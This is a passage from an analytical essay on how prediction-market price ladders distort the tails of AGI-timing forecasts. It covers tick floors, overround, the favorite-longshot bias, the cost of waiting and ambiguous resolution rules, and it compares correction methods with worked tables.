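Year 1 gets ten times its true probability and years 2 and 3 get none, but the four-year total is still correct at 2%. The first three asks are too high by 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 cents. These errors don't add up to 2 percentage points because the forecaster subtracts each price from the next. The floor only moves 0.9 percentage points from later years into year 1, and it could never move more than one tick.

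The 99-cent ceiling has the same effect at the late end of the distribution. If the last three rungs have true chances of 99.4%, 99.7% and 99.9%, all three trade at 99 cents. The ladder then implies no chance of AGI between those deadlines and a 1% chance after the last one, instead of 0.1%.

### Price floors in a bucket ladder

The errors add up in a bucket ladder, where an exchange sells each year as a separate contract. Suppose twelve of those years have a 0.2% chance each, or 2.4% in total. With a one-cent tick, each has an ask of 1 cent, so together they appear to have a 12% chance.

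If the other contracts are priced correctly at a total of 97.6 cents, the prices on the whole ladder add up to $1.096. A common fix is to divide every price by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 100%. This lowers the combined probability of the twelve years only to 10.9%, still more than four times the true figure. Rescaling shrinks every price by the same proportion, so most of the reduction falls on the contracts that were priced correctly.

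If n ranges each have a true probability p below the tick t, their asks are too high by n × (t − p) in total. Splitting the same years into more ranges therefore increases the error. With a tick of 0.1 cents, the twelve contracts could trade at 0.2 cents and the error would disappear.

A trader can't immediately sell every range for a total of $1.096 and pay out $1, because nobody is bidding 1 cent for the twelve cheap contracts. The trader can only place sell orders behind the existing ones. A forecaster who uses midpoints and counts the missing bids as zero gets a combined 6% for the twelve years, or 5.8% after rescaling.

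### Two real bucket ladders

Polymarket's ladder on Anthropic's valuation had an overround too, though the floor had little to do with it. Besides its seven ranges, the ladder had an eighth contract that would pay if Anthropic didn't go public by the end of 2027. With that contract included, the totals in autumn 2026 were:

| | Bids | Midpoints | Asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total of all eight prices | 87.8¢ | 100.9¢ | 114.0¢ |
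| $2 trillion or more, after rescaling | 4.2% | 7.8% | 10.5% |
| $1.50 to $1.75 trillion, after rescaling | 71.4% | 64.9% | 59.9% |

The asks exceeded the midpoints by 13.1 cents in total, but the two cheapest contracts, with asks of 0.3 and 0.6 cents, contributed only 0.2 cents of that. Most of the overround came from wide gaps between bid and ask. The widest was on the range from $2.00 to $2.25 trillion, with a bid of 3.2 cents and an ask of 11.1. Even after rescaling, the upper tail would be two and a half times as large with asks as with bids.

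The prices then changed for a reason unrelated to any of these distortions. *Anthropic's $1.5 Trillion IPO Odds Just Collapsed to 28%* (Duprey, 2026) reports that the range from $1.25 to $1.50 trillion led at about 62% on the morning of Anthropic's first trading day, up from 8% a month earlier. Duprey attributes this to Polymarket counting only shares outstanding. At the offering price, that made Anthropic worth about $1.1 trillion, compared with $1.5 trillion on a fully diluted count, which includes shares the company may still have to issue.

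News reports of the closing value also differed. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (ABC News, 2026) put it at roughly $1.75 trillion, and *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) put it at $1.3 trillion, though both gave a share price of about $97. By Polymarket's method, as Duprey describes it, the value was about $1.29 trillion, in a range that had a midpoint of 6.5 cents a few weeks earlier. A forecaster who had lowered that range's probability to correct for longshot bias would have made the forecast worse, though one surprise doesn't show that the range was underpriced. AGI contracts also depend on the details of their rules, so some of the probability in their tails may reflect uncertainty about those rules.

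An older ladder is more useful for measuring distortion, because another market priced the same outcomes. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, looked at contracts on where the S&P 500 stock index would finish 2003. These traded on Tradesports, an early betting exchange. For comparison, they estimated what the same contracts should cost from the prices of stock index options in Chicago. On July 23, 2003, with the index at 985, the prices for a $1 payout were:

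| Index at the end of 2003 | Tradesports bid | Tradesports ask | Price implied by options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1200 or more | 2¢ | 6¢ | 2.5¢ |
| 800 to 1199 (four ranges) | 78¢ | 98¢ | 90¢ |
| 700 to 799 | 3¢ | 8¢ | 5¢ |
| Under 700 (two ranges) | 9¢ | 15¢ | 3¢ |

Traders bid 4 and 5 cents for the two lowest ranges, a total of 9 cents for outcomes that the options market priced at 3. A price floor can't explain bids that high. After rescaling, the midpoints give an 11% chance of a finish below 700, almost four times the options figure. Wolfers and Zitzewitz conclude that both extremes were overpriced, but the evidence is much weaker at the top, where the options price falls between the bid and the ask. Options on extreme moves may also be overpriced. If so, the lower tail was even more overpriced than the comparison suggests.

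### How a pull toward 50 cents widens the distribution

The favorite-longshot bias also affects contracts well above the price floor. A simple way to model it uses odds, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If P is the price in dollars and p is the true probability, suppose that

log(P / (1 − P)) = k × log(p / (1 − p))

Prices equal probabilities when k is 1, but when k is below 1, every price except 50 cents moves toward 50 cents. For a 2% event, the logarithm of the odds is −3.89. Multiplying this by k = 0.8 gives −3.11, which corresponds to a price of 4.3 cents. By the same calculation, a 98% event costs 95.7 cents.

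This equation inverts the one Le fitted to Kalshi and Polymarket trades, so that it predicts prices from probabilities. If prices don't lean toward YES or NO overall, k is 1 divided by Le's slope b. Le's average slope of 1.32 for trades more than a month before closing gives a k of about 0.76.

The effect on dates is easiest to see with a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with somewhat fatter tails than the normal distribution. If its median is m and its scale is s, the chance of AGI by date t is

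1 / (1 + exp(−(t − m) / s))

The log-odds of that chance are simply (t − m) / s. Multiplying them by k has the same effect as replacing s with s / k. The prices therefore trace out another logistic distribution with the same median, but 1 / k times as wide. With a median at the start of 2032, a scale of two years and k = 0.8, the scale grows to two and a half years:

| Date of AGI | True probability | Implied by prices |
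|---|---|---|
| Before 2028 | 11.9% | 16.8% |
| 2028–2029 | 15.0% | 14.2% |
| 2030–2031 | 23.1% | 19.0% |
| 2032–2033 | 23.1% | 19.0% |
| 2034–2035 | 15.0% | 14.2% |
| 2036–2039 | 10.1% | 12.9% |
| 2040 or later | 1.8% | 3.9% |

The early tail gains 4.9 points and the late tail 2.1, but the late tail more than doubles, while the early one grows by about 40%. The same k changes small probabilities by a larger factor. (A logistic curve has no starting date, so the early tail here includes a 7.6% chance of AGI before 2027. A forecaster would normally use a curve that starts today.)

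### Does the model fit the tails?

The bias on Polymarket mostly runs in the same direction as in the model. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe weighted contracts equally, purchases in every price band from 4 cents to just under 50 paid out less often than their prices implied, while those in every band from 50 cents up paid out more often.

The sizes of the errors fit much less well. The 5.9-point error at 35 to 40 cents corresponds to a k of about 0.66. With that k, a 3-cent contract would have a true probability of 0.5%, an error of 2.5 points. The actual errors below 10 cents were at most about half a point, and they changed sign from one narrow price band to the next. So a forecaster who estimated k from mid-priced contracts and applied it to the cheapest ones would overstate the distortion in the tails.

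The bias can also be reversed. Le found that weather contracts in the last two days before closing had slopes below 1, so their prices were too extreme. Those trading at 75 cents paid out only about 69% of the time. A ladder with that bias would have tails that are too thin. No single k fits Qiu and Qiu's temperature ladders, since longshots were overpriced at one horizon and favorites at another.

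Wolfers and Zitzewitz report a more direct test of whether ladders are too wide. Traders could bet on economic statistics due out later the same week, using ten to twenty contracts per statistic. Each ladder implied an average size for the forecast error, which could then be compared with the actual errors:

| Statistic | Releases | Error implied by prices | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly change in US jobs | 16 | 65,700 | 72,200 |
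| Monthly change in retail sales | 12 | 0.34 points | 0.46 points |
| Manufacturing index | 11 | 1.58 points | 1.07 points |

The ladder for the manufacturing index was too wide, and the other two were somewhat too narrow. With so few releases, these differences could be due to chance, and the bets lasted days instead of years. Still, the results count against assuming that every ladder exaggerates uncertainty.

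### When the median moves too

The median stays in place only if the bias pulls prices toward exactly 50 cents. Suppose instead that it pulls them toward some other neutral price. Traders who prefer buying YES would raise the neutral price, because contracts slightly above 50 cents would then be too expensive as well. For the logistic distribution above, again with k = 0.8, the results are:

| Neutral price | Implied median | Before 2028 | 2040 or later |
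|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | Start of 2032 | 11.9% | 1.8% |
| 30¢ | June 2032 | 14.6% | 4.6% |
| 50¢ | Start of 2032 | 16.8% | 3.9% |
| 70¢ | Late July 2031 | 19.3% | 3.3% |

A neutral price of 70 cents makes AGI look about five months closer, and 30 cents makes it look about five months further away. Both tails are too large in both cases, but a preference for YES adds more to the early tail and less to the late one.

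The evidence for such a preference is mixed. A straight line fitted to the profits on Kalshi's YES contracts crosses zero at about 51 cents, so there is little sign of one there. But Borghesi's *Price Biases in a Prediction Market* found that contracts on American football games on Tradesports were overpriced on average, which suggested a shortage of sellers. The errors were also larger for low-priced contracts than for high-priced ones. The intercept in Le's equation allows for a lean toward YES or NO, and Le warns that the slope alone can mislead when the intercept isn't close to zero.

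In a bucket ladder, the neutral price may depend on how many ranges the exchange offers. Page and Clemen describe psychological research in which people start by giving every listed option the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know. They start from 50% with two options and 20% with five.

Suppose the true chances of AGI are 30% before 2030, 50% from 2030 to 2034, and 20% from 2035 on. Traders' estimates give 80% weight to these chances and 20% to an equal split among the listed ranges. With three ranges, the last one costs 22.7 cents. If the exchange splits it into three, each of the five ranges has an equal share of 20%, and the three late ranges cost 28 cents in total. The median moves about five months later, from early 2032 to the middle of that year, only because the exchange listed more late dates. Page and Clemen cite experiments in which prediction markets showed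 this kind of bias, but describe the evidence from real markets as only suggestive.

### Why later rungs are less reliable

The gap between buyers' and sellers' price limits widens with the time to resolution, so larger pricing errors can persist in contracts with later dates. If traders give up a return of 4% a year, the gap is 3.8 cents at one year, 17.8 cents at five and 39.9 cents at thirteen. At 0.5% a year, it is 0.5, 2.5 and 6.3 cents.

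Page and Clemen's model explains why prices might stray toward 50 cents. Suppose traders require $1.10 at resolution for every dollar they commit today. At a price of 80 cents, a buyer must believe the chance is above 88%, while a seller must believe it is below 78%. Traders whose estimates fall between 2 points below the price and 8 points above it stay out. If traders' estimates cluster near the true probability, which in this model is above the price, more buyers than sellers stay out and the price falls. At 20 cents the pattern reverses and the price rises. Longer waits widen the range of estimates that keep traders out, so k should be lower for later rungs.

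In the logistic example, setting k to 0.95 for the 2028 rung and 0.7 for the 2040 rung raises the early tail from 11.9% to 13.0% and the late tail from 1.8% to 5.7%. Discounting can therefore triple the late tail while hardly changing the early one.

The early payout on YES limits this effect, because it shortens the wait for anyone who bets against the late tail by buying YES on the last rung. Suppose everyone is certain that AGI will arrive in exactly five years. At 4% a year, YES on "before 2040" is worth 82 cents, so the ladder could show a late tail of up to 18% even though nobody believes in it. If buyers had to wait until 2040, YES would be worth only 60 cents. Traders who bet against the early tail get no early payout, because they have to buy NO.

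Discounting also weakens the rule that a contract with a later deadline can't be cheaper than one with an earlier deadline. Traders enforce this rule by buying YES on the later deadline and NO on the earlier one. Together these pay at least $1, but perhaps not until the earlier deadline. If that deadline is five years away, the guaranteed dollar is worth 82 cents today. The later contract could then be almost 18 cents cheaper than the earlier one without offering a certain profit, and subtracting the earlier price from the later one would give a negative probability that AGI arrives between the two deadlines.

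### Median, mean and outer percentiles

The invented ladder with deadlines in 2028, 2033 and 2040 shows which summaries of a distribution are most sensitive to errors in the tails. Without distortion, its YES prices are 3, 60 and 95 cents. Adding 3 cents to the price of YES for 2028 and NO for 2040, the cheap sides, changes the YES prices to 6, 60 and 92 cents. The dates in the table assume that probability is spread evenly within each interval, starting from January 2027.

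| Summary of the distribution | Without distortion | With distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | March 2028 | October 2027 |
| 10th percentile | August 2028 | May 2028 |
| Median | February 2032 | January 2032 |
| 90th percentile | January 2039 | July 2039 |
| 95th percentile | January 2040 | After the last rung |
| Mean, if the late tail averages 2060 | December 2033 | August 2034 |
| Mean, if the late tail averages 2100 | December 2035 | October 2037 |

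The median moves by less than three weeks, while the 10th and 90th percentiles move by several months. The 95th percentile can no longer be assigned a date, because the ladder gives only a 92% chance of AGI before 2040 and contains no information on later dates.

The mean moves later by 7 or 22 months, depending on an assumption that can't be tested with the prices in the ladder. The two tails gain the same amount of probability, but the late tail moves the mean more because its dates can be decades after the median, while early dates can be only a few years before it. If the late tail includes a chance that AGI never arrives, the mean doesn't exist.

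The mean is also sensitive to this bias under a curve with a long late tail, which needs no separate assumption about the average late date. Suppose the odds of AGI within t years of the start of 2027 are (t / 5)², which puts the median at the start of 2032 and the mean wait at 7.9 years. With k = 0.8, the exponent falls from 2 to 1.6. The median stays the same, but the mean wait rises to 10.6 years. If the exponent starts at 1.25, the mean wait is about 21 years, and the same bias lowers the exponent to 1, which makes the mean infinite.

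Price floors have a much smaller effect on a cumulative ladder. Moving 0.9 percentage points of probability from around 2038 to a late tail that averages 2060 delays the mean by about 0.2 years and does not change the median. In a bucket ladder, floors can move both. If the twelve cheap contracts from the earlier example cover 2040 to 2051, and the remaining probability follows the logistic curve centered on 2032, the one-cent asks delay the median by nearly five months and the mean by about 14 months, even after rescaling.

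## How much of the tail in real AGI ladders do these effects explain?

Kalshi's ladder on whether any company will announce AGI is a good test case because it has many rungs and a wide range of prices. In April 2026 it had thirteen rungs, with deadlines from July 2026 to the start of 2031. Octagon AI, a site that publishes automated analyses of prediction markets, lists a YES price and a NO price for each. Each pair adds up to between $1.01 and $1.07, which suggests that these are the prices at which a taker can buy. If so, the bid for YES is $1 minus the NO price. The table compares six of these rungs with Kalshi's quotes two months later.

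| Deadline | Bid/ask, about April 8 | Midpoint | Bid/ask, June 8 | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before October 2026 | 16/19¢ | 17.5¢ | 6/7¢ | 6.5¢ |
| Before 2027 | 23/28¢ | 25.5¢ | 14/16¢ | 15¢ |
| Before 2028 | 42/49¢ | 45.5¢ | 45/48¢ | 46.5¢ |
| Before 2029 | 59/63¢ | 61¢ | 62/64¢ | 63¢ |
| Before 2030 | 61/62¢ | 61.5¢ | 68/72¢ | 70¢ |
| Before 2031 | 59/64¢ | 61.5¢ | 69/73¢ | 71¢ |

Subtracting each midpoint from the next gives the implied distribution:

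| Date of announcement | April | June |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2026 | 17.5% | 6.5% |
| October to December 2026 | 8% | 8.5% |
| 2027 | 20% | 31.5% |
| 2028 | 15.5% | 16.5% |
| 2029 | 0.5% | 7% |
| 2030 | 0% | 1% |
| 2031 or later, or never | 38.5% | 29% |

The late tail is large in both months, and it doesn't come from a cheap contract. In June a taker had to pay 31 cents for NO on the last rung, so a bias confined to prices below 10 cents wouldn't affect that price. Only the October 2026 rung was priced that low.

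The late tail also shrank by 9.5 points in two months. The cost of waiting until 2031 hardly changed in that time, so most of the drop must come from new beliefs or random movement in a thin market. Solflare displays 64%, 71% and 73% for the last three rungs, close to the June asks. Calculating the late tail from the 73% gives 27% instead of 29%.

### Negative probabilities

The last trades before June 8 were at 72 cents for the 2030 deadline and 69 cents for the 2031 deadline. Read as probabilities, these prices imply a −3% chance that the first announcement comes during 2030. The 72-cent trade was at the ask and the 69-cent trade was at the bid, which is enough to produce the inversion even if nobody believes that the later deadline is less likely to be met.

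Nobody could profit from it either. YES on 2031 cost 73 cents and NO on 2030 cost 32 cents, so the pair cost $1.05 and guaranteed only $1. Midpoint prices give 2030 a 1% chance.

Other dates show the same problem. As of March 28, PredictMarketCap's *Will any company announce that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) gives 51% for an announcement before April 2028 and 48% for one before July 2028. In Octagon AI's April data, the last trades imply a negative probability for three periods, the lowest being −4% for the first quarter of 2028, but the midpoints of all thirteen rungs never fall from one deadline to the next.

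Using midpoints doesn't remove every oddity, though. At the June midpoints, the chance that a company makes the first announcement in a given year, if none has done so before, is 37% for 2027, 31% for 2028, 19% for 2029 and only 3% for 2030. Such a sudden drop is hard to explain. But the bid and ask on the last two rungs are 4 cents apart, so the overall chance of a first announcement in 2030 could be as high as 5%, which would make the decline much smoother. Part of the late tail, perhaps a few points, may therefore belong in 2030.

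### The floor, fees and the cost of waiting

The price floor explains almost none of the tail. The cheapest rung in the June table had a bid of 6 cents, six times Kalshi's largest tick. Only the July 2026 rung, which had about three weeks left, could have been cheap enough for the floor to matter, and even then the error would have been less than 1 point.

Fees matter slightly more. Under Kalshi's formula, a taker with a large order pays about 0.4 cents per contract on the October rung, 0.9 cents on the 2027 rung and 1.4 to 1.7 cents on the later ones. A taker can't expect to profit from correcting a pricing error smaller than the fee.

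The cost of waiting depends on what a trader could earn elsewhere. The next table shows how far the June midpoints could be from the true probability before a trader could profit by betting against the error and holding the contract until it pays. The first figure in each pair is for a trader who gives up 0.5% a year, roughly the cost to someone who gets Kalshi's interest and could earn 4% elsewhere. The second is for a trader who gives up the full 4%. Because YES pays soon after an announcement, the last column uses the announcement dates that the ladder implies.

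| Deadline | Time left | YES too high by up to | YES too low by up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before October 2026 | 4 months | 0.1 / 1.2 points | 0.0 / 0.0 points |
| Before 2027 | 7 months | 0.2 / 1.9 points | 0.0 / 0.2 points |
| Before 2028 | 19 months | 0.4 / 3.4 points | 0.2 / 1.5 points |
| Before 2029 | 31 months | 0.5 / 3.9 points | 0.4 / 2.9 points |
| Before 2030 | 43 months | 0.5 / 4.5 points | 0.5 / 3.7 points |
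| Before 2031 | 55 months | 0.7 / 5.7 points | 0.5 / 3.9 points |

The column where YES is too high applies to the early tail. With interest, waiting could add 0.2 percentage points to the 15% chance of an announcement before 2027, compared with about 2 points without interest.

The late tail is too large when YES on the last rung is priced too low. The true late tail could then be 28.5% with interest or about 25% without it. If YES holders had to wait until 2031 for their money, the figure without interest would be about 15%. Early payout makes such a large difference because the ladder's prices imply an average wait of 1.4 years for an announcement that comes before 2031.

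These are limits, not estimates. The cost of waiting allows the price to be wrong in either direction, so the late tail could also be too small.

### What the favorite-longshot bias could add

The bias is harder to estimate because measurements of it disagree. One option is the straight line that Bürgi and colleagues fitted to profits on Kalshi's YES contracts, which gives small corrections but covers only the last ten days of trading. Another is Le's equation for trades made more than a month before closing, using either the average slope of 1.32 or the politics slope of 1.73. All six June midpoints fall within the price range that Le studied. The corrected probabilities below assume that prices don't lean toward YES or NO.

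| Deadline | June midpoint | Kalshi line | Le, average | Le, politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before October 2026 | 6.5% | 5.0% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| Before 2027 | 15% | 13.8% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Before 2028 | 46.5% | 46.3% | 45.4% | 44.0% |
| Before 2029 | 63% | 63.4% | 66.9% | 71.5% |
| Before 2030 | 70% | 70.6% | 75.4% | 81.2% |
| Before 2031 | 71% | 71.7% | 76.5% | 82.5% |
| Late tail | 29% | 28.3% | 23.5% | 17.5% |

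With Le's average slope, the bias accounts for 5.5 of the 29 points in the late tail, or about a fifth, and 5.8 of the 15 points in the early tail (before 2027), or nearly two-fifths. If probability is spread evenly within 2028, the median falls in the middle of March that year both before and after the correction.

Even the politics slope leaves a late tail of 17.5%. To bring it down to 5%, the slope would have to be about 3.3, nearly twice that of any Kalshi category. So the favorite-longshot bias can't explain most of the late tail unless AGI contracts are far more distorted than those economists have studied. That is possible, since those studies contain few contracts with several years left, but there is no direct evidence for it.

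The politics slope could also be the wrong one for AGI announcements. If they behave more like entertainment contracts, where Le's slope was 0.96, the late tail is slightly too small and should be 29.7%. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found a different pattern on Polymarket. Contracts below 10 cents were off by at most about half a point, which would leave the October rung close to its June price. Contracts at 60 to 65 cents paid out 7.3 points more often than their prices implied, which would raise the 2029 rung from 63% to about 70%.

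Adding these corrections to the ones for waiting would count any effect of locked-up money twice, because Le's slopes come from actual prices, which already include that effect.

### Very little money is at stake

On the earliest rungs, random price movements may matter more than any of these biases. According to Octagon AI, the July 2026 rung jumped from 5 to 14 cents on March 28, fell from 16 to 7 on April 1, fell from 14 to 6 on April 5 and rose back to 14 the next day. Octagon found no news to explain the moves, and on many days nobody traded. The moves may have happened without anyone changing their opinion. If the best bid was around 6 cents and the best ask around 14, the last price would fall by about 8 cents whenever a seller followed a buyer.

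Only 5,024 contracts had traded on that rung since it opened, so the open interest (the number of contracts traders still held) couldn't have been higher than that. Each contract is backed by $1, so the two sides together had at most $5,024 at stake. Drew reports in *When Will We Reach AGI* that bets on the latest OpenAI model release had reached nearly $10 million in a single week.

Suppose a trader had been confident in April that the chance of an announcement before July was 5%. The bid was 11 cents, so selling 5,024 contracts at that price would have brought an expected profit of about $300 before fees, on roughly $4,500 of collateral. That is a good return for twelve weeks, even after subtracting the cost of waiting, which was less than a cent per contract. But $300 is a small reward for studying the rules and following the news, and the trader could probably have sold far fewer than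 5,024 contracts at 11 cents.

So a thin market can leave an early rung several points too high or too low, even if traders have no general preference for longshots. A forecaster can partly cancel these random errors by averaging quotes over several weeks, but a bias would remain.

### How the early rungs turned out

The October rung gives some idea of how reliable the April prices were. Its midpoint fell from 17.5 to 6.5 cents by June 8. Some decline was expected because less time was left for an announcement. If an announcement had been equally likely on every day until October, the chance would have dropped from 17.5% to about 12%, so the shorter time doesn't explain the other 5 or 6 points.

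The April price may have been inflated, or announcements may have been more likely on some days than others. Octagon AI identified the second quarter as the busiest time of the year for technology companies' events, with Google's developer conference in May and Microsoft's in early June. Traders who expected a claim at one of those events would have had good reason to lower their estimates afterward.

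The July rung almost certainly expired worthless. According to Octagon AI, the contracts close early if there is a qualifying announcement. The later rungs were still trading on June 8, and in September reporters were still asking OpenAI whether it was formally declaring AGI. A smaller company could have made a qualifying claim in the last weeks of June, but that seems unlikely.

This result is very weak evidence about whether the April price was too high. The contract would fail 86.5% of the time if its true chance was 13.5%, the midpoint at the time, and 97% of the time if its true chance was 3%, so the failure favors the lower estimate by a ratio of only about 1.1 to 1. Counting the October rung as a second test adds little evidence because the two contracts overlap.

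### Did "Welcome to the AGI era" count?

The October rung had four weeks left when Greg Brockman made his remarks at the launch of GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Fried reports that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, but that he left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. "Reached" is one of the four verbs that count under Kalshi's any-company rules, but the word is Fried's paraphrase, and the rules require an official announcement by a company, not its president's personal belief. Asked whether Astra could mark the arrival of AGI, Brockman said only that "it might be about this model". Siegler quotes a report that Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing".

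News outlets were less careful about the difference. The headline of International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) attributes the claim about an AGI era to OpenAI. According to a subheading in Constantin's article, Brockman told reporters that Astra qualifies as AGI. Kalshi can use news reports to verify an announcement, so a trader who had read only those two reports could reasonably have expected a payout.

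Under the any-company rules, the remark probably doesn't qualify, because Brockman had a direct opportunity to make a formal declaration and didn't take it. If so, the October rung should have paid NO unless another company made a qualifying announcement before the deadline. Neither Fried nor Siegler mentions a ruling by Kalshi or Polymarket, but both wrote on the day of the launch. Accepting the remark would have ended trading on Kalshi's whole ladder, so if any rung kept trading in the following months, Kalshi didn't accept it.

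The contracts on OpenAI alone were more exposed to ambiguity, since their rules don't list which wordings qualify. Drew found prices of 11% to 15% for an OpenAI announcement within the following calendar year. Those prices reflected both traders' expectations about the technology and their doubts about how an exchange would read an ambiguous statement.

### When a vague rule justifies a high price

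Suppose a trader puts the chance of a formal, unmistakable announcement before October at 2%. The trader also sees a 30% chance of an ambiguous remark and thinks the exchange would accept it one time in five. The contract is then worth

2% + 30% × 20% = 8%

In this example, 8 cents is exactly the right price, but someone who considered only formal announcements would think it four times too high. The ambiguity accounts for 6 of the 8 cents.

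The October rung traded at 6.5 cents in June, and an ambiguous remark followed in September. If the contract resolved NO, that doesn't show the buyers were wrong, because they were betting partly on such a remark, which happened, and partly on how the exchange would rule on it. If the exchange had ruled YES, a forecaster who had cut the price to 2.9% to correct for longshot bias would have looked badly mistaken.

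Vague rules justify a higher price only if traders think the exchange might accept an ambiguous remark, however often they expect such remarks. The argument from vague rules is also weaker for the any-company ladder than for the OpenAI ladder, because the any-company rules exclude phrases such as "near-AGI". But the any-company ladder has additional uncertainty because many companies could make a claim, including startups that need publicity.

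If traders are paying for the chance that an unclear statement will count, the price should jump after such a statement and collapse once the exchange rejects it. The favorite-longshot bias alone gives no reason to expect either movement. After September 3, the main question left was how Kalshi would rule, so the October rung's price in the days that followed is better evidence than its price in June.

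### Could traders sincerely expect a long wait?

A 29% late tail looks ordinary next to forecasts made outside Kalshi, though those forecasts concern capabilities, not announcements. But according to Octagon AI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects AGI within one to three years, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has pointed to 2027 or 2028. A trader who took those dates at face value would put little probability on 2031 or later.

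Drew reports that the play-money market on Manifold had a median AGI date of 2036, eight years later than the median in Kalshi's ladder. A trader who shared that forecast and expected companies to announce AGI only once they had built it would find a late tail of 29% too small.

These forecasts make it plausible that traders sincerely disagree by many years, though they don't show which view is right, and the forecasters may mean different things by AGI. Suppose 62% of the money in the market comes from traders who put the chance of an announcement in 2031 or later at 10%, and the rest from traders who put it at 60%. The average, weighted by money, is 29% without any bias.

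Kalshi's late tail also includes the possibility that companies build AGI but never say so in the required words. Octagon AI notes that Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, has called the idea of AGI as a single, definitive point outdated. Siegler doubts that there will be one moment when everything changes. If other companies adopt this view, they may stop using the term or use it as loosely as Brockman did.

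Suppose traders see an 85% chance of AGI-level technology before 2031. If it arrives, they think there is an 80% chance that some company announces it in words that qualify, and if it doesn't, a 20% chance that some company claims it anyway. The probability of a payout is then

85% × 80% + 15% × 20% = 71%

That equals the June midpoint for the last rung. The late tail would be 29%, although these traders put the chance that the technology arrives in 2031 or later at only 15%.

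## How can a forecaster correct the tails?

A forecaster should start with the corrections that only require reading the quotes properly. Other corrections depend on an estimate of how biased traders are, and a wrong estimate can remove real probability along with the distortion.

### Read the quotes instead of the last trade

A forecaster can start by recording the bid and ask on every rung at the same moment and treating each pair as a range. A bid of 3 cents and an ask of 5 cents imply a probability of roughly 3% to 5%. If nobody is bidding and the ask is one tick, the range runs from zero to one tick, and any single number within it is a guess.

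This assumes that the quotes are fresh. Angelini (2026), in *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs*, turned Kalshi contracts on monthly US inflation into distributions, using prices up to 24 hours old. When inflation came in 0.1 percentage points above economists' forecasts, traders' probability that the next month's figure would exceed 0.3% was about 4.7 percentage points higher. With prices no more than an hour old, the estimate was 12 percentage points. The smaller sample left by the one-hour limit may explain part of the difference, but stale prices could have hidden much of the reaction.

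It also helps to discard ladders with very poor quotes. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (Crosier, 2026) drops a Kalshi temperature ladder if it has fewer than three quoted ranges, a gap of more than 50 cents between bid and ask, or midpoints that add up to more than 30% above or below $1. These limits are too loose for measuring a tail. A rung with a bid of 1 cent and an ask of 9 cents would pass, though its midpoint of 5 cents is a poor estimate of the probability.

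### Make the probabilities rise with the deadline

The chance of AGI by a later date can't be lower than the chance by an earlier one. A forecaster can combine this rule with the quotes to get limits for each rung:

- The lower limit is the highest bid on that rung or any earlier one.
- The upper limit is the lowest ask on that rung or any later one.

Any curve that never decreases and stays inside the quotes must lie between these limits. If two neighboring midpoints are in the wrong order, the simplest fix is to give both rungs the midpoints' average, provided it falls within the limits.

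No such curve exists if the bid for an earlier date is higher than the ask for a later one. One of the quotes may be stale, or traders may be discounting the later contract because they have to wait longer for their money. The forecaster then has to widen the quotes or drop one of the contracts.

Angelini uses a cruder method, which sets negative probabilities to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 100%. This works well for small violations, but it spreads the correction over the whole distribution. An inversion between 2036 and 2040 would slightly lower the estimated chance of AGI next year for no good reason.

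Fitting a smooth curve, such as a logistic one, takes more care. The curve may not match every quote, and its shape beyond the last rung comes entirely from the formula.

### Remove the overround from a bucket ladder

This step applies only to bucket ladders, because cumulative prices have no fixed total. Using midpoints usually removes most of the overround, as it did in Polymarket's ladder on Anthropic's valuation. There are several ways to remove the rest:

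- The proportional method divides every price by the total.
- The power method raises every price to the same exponent, chosen so that the results add up to 1.
- Shin's method assumes that a bookmaker shortened the odds to protect himself from insiders.

Koning and Zijm (2022), in *Betting market efficiency and prediction in binary choice models*, give the formula for Shin's method as

probability = [√(z² + 4(1 − z) × P² / B) − z] / [2(1 − z)]

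Here P is the price in dollars, B is the total of all the prices, and z is the insiders' share of the betting. The forecaster tries values of z until the probabilities add up to 1.

In *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis*, Goto, Takeishi and Yairi (2026) propose a fourth method, which subtracts a multiple of √(1 − P) from each price. It takes slightly more, in cents, off a cheap contract than off an expensive one. The table shows all four methods applied to an invented ladder whose prices add up to $1.10.

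| Date of AGI | Price | Proportional | Power | Shin | Goto and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2028 | 5¢ | 4.5% | 3.8% | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| 2028–2029 | 25¢ | 22.7% | 21.9% | 22.5% | 22.4% |
| 2030–2034 | 60¢ | 54.5% | 57.2% | 56.4% | 58.1% |
| 2035 or later, or never | 20¢ | 18.2% | 17.2% | 17.7% | 17.3% |

The methods nearly agree on the ranges priced at 20 and 25 cents, but the highest estimate for the earliest dates is more than twice the lowest. The power method uses an exponent of about 1.095 here, and Shin's method gives a z of 3.5%.

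Goto and colleagues compared the methods on 90,014 football matches at five bookmakers. The power method was more accurate than the proportional one at all five, and their own method was the most accurate at most of them. But the scores were all close to 1.00, and the largest gap between two methods at any bookmaker was about 0.001. Koning and Zijm found that Shin's method gave unbiased probabilities in England's Premier League, but that both it and the proportional method underestimated favorites' chances in Spain's La Liga.

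These results are a weak guide to AGI ladders, because a football match has only three outcomes and usually none has a chance as low as 1%. Two of the methods also rest on doubtful assumptions. The proportional method assumes that bettors lose the same share of their money on every outcome, which contradicts the favorite-longshot bias. Shin's method assumes that a bookmaker sets the prices, but an exchange has no bookmaker. The method of Goto and colleagues would give a 2-cent contract in the table's ladder a negative probability. They switch to the proportional method when this happens. Such cases made up less than 0.1% of their matches but could be common in a ladder with many low-priced ranges.

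In the football data, methods that adjust for the bias also tended to predict too few draws, while the proportional method's predictions were not significantly off. Goto and colleagues suggest that draws, which are often longshots, have a weaker bias than wins. Two contracts at the same price may therefore need different corrections.

### Subtract the price of an event nobody expects

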